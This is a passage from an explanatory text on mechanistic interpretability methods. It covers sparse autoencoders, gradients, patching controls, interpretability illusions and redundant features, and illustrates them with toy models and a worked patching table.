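Defenders of SAEs also reply that it doesn't matter whether a model stores "red" and "square" separately or "red square" as one feature. If a later neuron responds to redness, "red square" and "red circle" will contribute equally to it, and a researcher can recover "red" by looking at both. They consider it valuable just to know that the model represents colours and shapes in some form. Critics answer that the plain neurons already show this, and record the activations without any error. They think the hard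 part is finding out which combinations the later layers use, and that if a researcher has to trace those layers to do it, the activations alone weren't enough.

Gradients can also help show which direction a later neuron responds to. If the neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), its gradient with respect to these inputs is (1, 1) when it is active and (0, 0) otherwise. Every non-zero gradient therefore points along the one direction the neuron responds to, however the activations x₁ and x₂ are distributed. In a full-sized model, though, many computations contribute to each gradient, and researchers who have tried to learn sparse features from such quantities found the training brittle.

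Despite the objection, an explanation still needs the input side. A complete account of a classifier's weights might show that it separates A from B, but nobody can tell whether the classifier is safe to use without knowing what A and B are, and that can only be learned from the data.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) treat the problem as statistical. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability methods, including causal analyses, have the same weakness, since they can produce plausible explanations of networks with random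 weights. An intervention is therefore not enough by itself to establish an explanation. They recommend treating an explanation as an estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternative accounts of the computation.

### How an intervention can find a route the model doesn't use

The three-number model, whose output is the sum of the second and third numbers, showed how a successful intervention can support a false account. Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute the general pattern to Makelov and colleagues. In this pattern, the edit affects the output through a part of the direction that is normally dormant, meaning it doesn't vary with the concept.

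A researcher can expose this by patching the parts separately. In the three-number model, the state is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B, and the suspected direction v weights the first and second numbers equally.

| What the researcher copies from A to B | State on B afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The first number | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
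| The value along v | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| The third number | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

Neither part of v changes the output when patched alone, so the effect must come from mixing them. In a real model, a researcher can use the weights of the next step to find the part of a direction that the step ignores, then remove that part and repeat the intervention. If the effect disappears, the first result was probably an illusion of this kind. Another warning sign is that the second number in the edited state is 1, while it is 0 on both natural inputs.

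Lamsiyah and colleagues list further controls. A null edit replaces a feature's value with the same value. If this changes anything, the procedure itself is disturbing the model. A random edit of the same size as the real one shows how much any disturbance of that size would change the output. Taking replacement values from real inputs helps keep the feature within its usual range. Measuring unrelated outputs shows whether the effect is specific. If raising 4117 makes "of" more likely after every word, 4117 is a poor candidate for a feature about units.

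### When removing a feature changes nothing

Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. Suppose a model adds two features, p and q, but caps the sum at 1, and both have an activation of 1. Removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither. Removing both reduces the output to 0, and restoring either one brings it back to 1.

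The gradient also fails here because the uncapped sum is 2, so a small change to p or q makes no difference. The formula that Guo and colleagues recommend therefore gives an effect of zero for both features. It estimates the effect of a small edit and can miss the effect of a large edit or of several edits combined.

Redundancy also differs from spreading a computation across many features. If the output is the average of 100 features, removing one changes it slightly, and a sensitive enough measurement will detect the change. In the capped example, removing any one feature leaves the output the same, so there is no change to detect. Either redundancy or a spread-out computation could explain why Huang and colleagues failed to change an answer by patching one neuron, and why Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

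The obvious remedy is to remove features in groups, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of features. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs and more than 10^30 groups of all sizes. Activation patterns can help narrow the search, because features that do the same job are likely to be active on the same inputs. A researcher could begin with features that usually activate alongside the one under study and whose vectors promote similar tokens.

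### What an activation pattern can stand for

How much evidence an activation pattern provides depends on the claim. A fraud monitor needs a feature that is active on fraud and inactive elsewhere. The activation pattern is sufficient evidence for this purpose if it holds on the text the monitor will process, whether or not later layers use the feature. Describing the feature's effect on the output would add little.

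To change a model's behaviour, researchers can use activation patterns to shortlist features, gradients to rank them with little compute, and interventions to test the best ones. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, similarly report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. Choosing the feature with the cleanest examples would leave out the most important evidence, which is the feature's effect on behaviour.

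We can infer what a feature represents to the model from what activates it only if its effect on the output is consistent with that interpretation. This is easiest to check in the last layer, where the feature's vector directly shows which tokens it promotes. In earlier layers, the feature should have an effect related to the property that seems to activate it, on inputs where that property occurs naturally. The effect should remain after removing any part of the feature's direction that has no effect on the next step, and an edit of the same size in a random direction should not produce it.

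A researcher could remove feature 4117 and check whether the probability of "of" after "cup" changes and whether the model can still convert cups into millilitres. If only the probability changed, the researcher would have to look for other features that carry the unit before deciding that 4117 plays no part in the conversion. If the model could still convert cups with only those other features removed, but not with 4117 removed too, then 4117 would be one of several features that can supply the unit. If removing 4117 never affected the conversion, whichever other features were removed with it, "makes 'of' more likely after a unit of measurement" would be a better description than "units of measurement".
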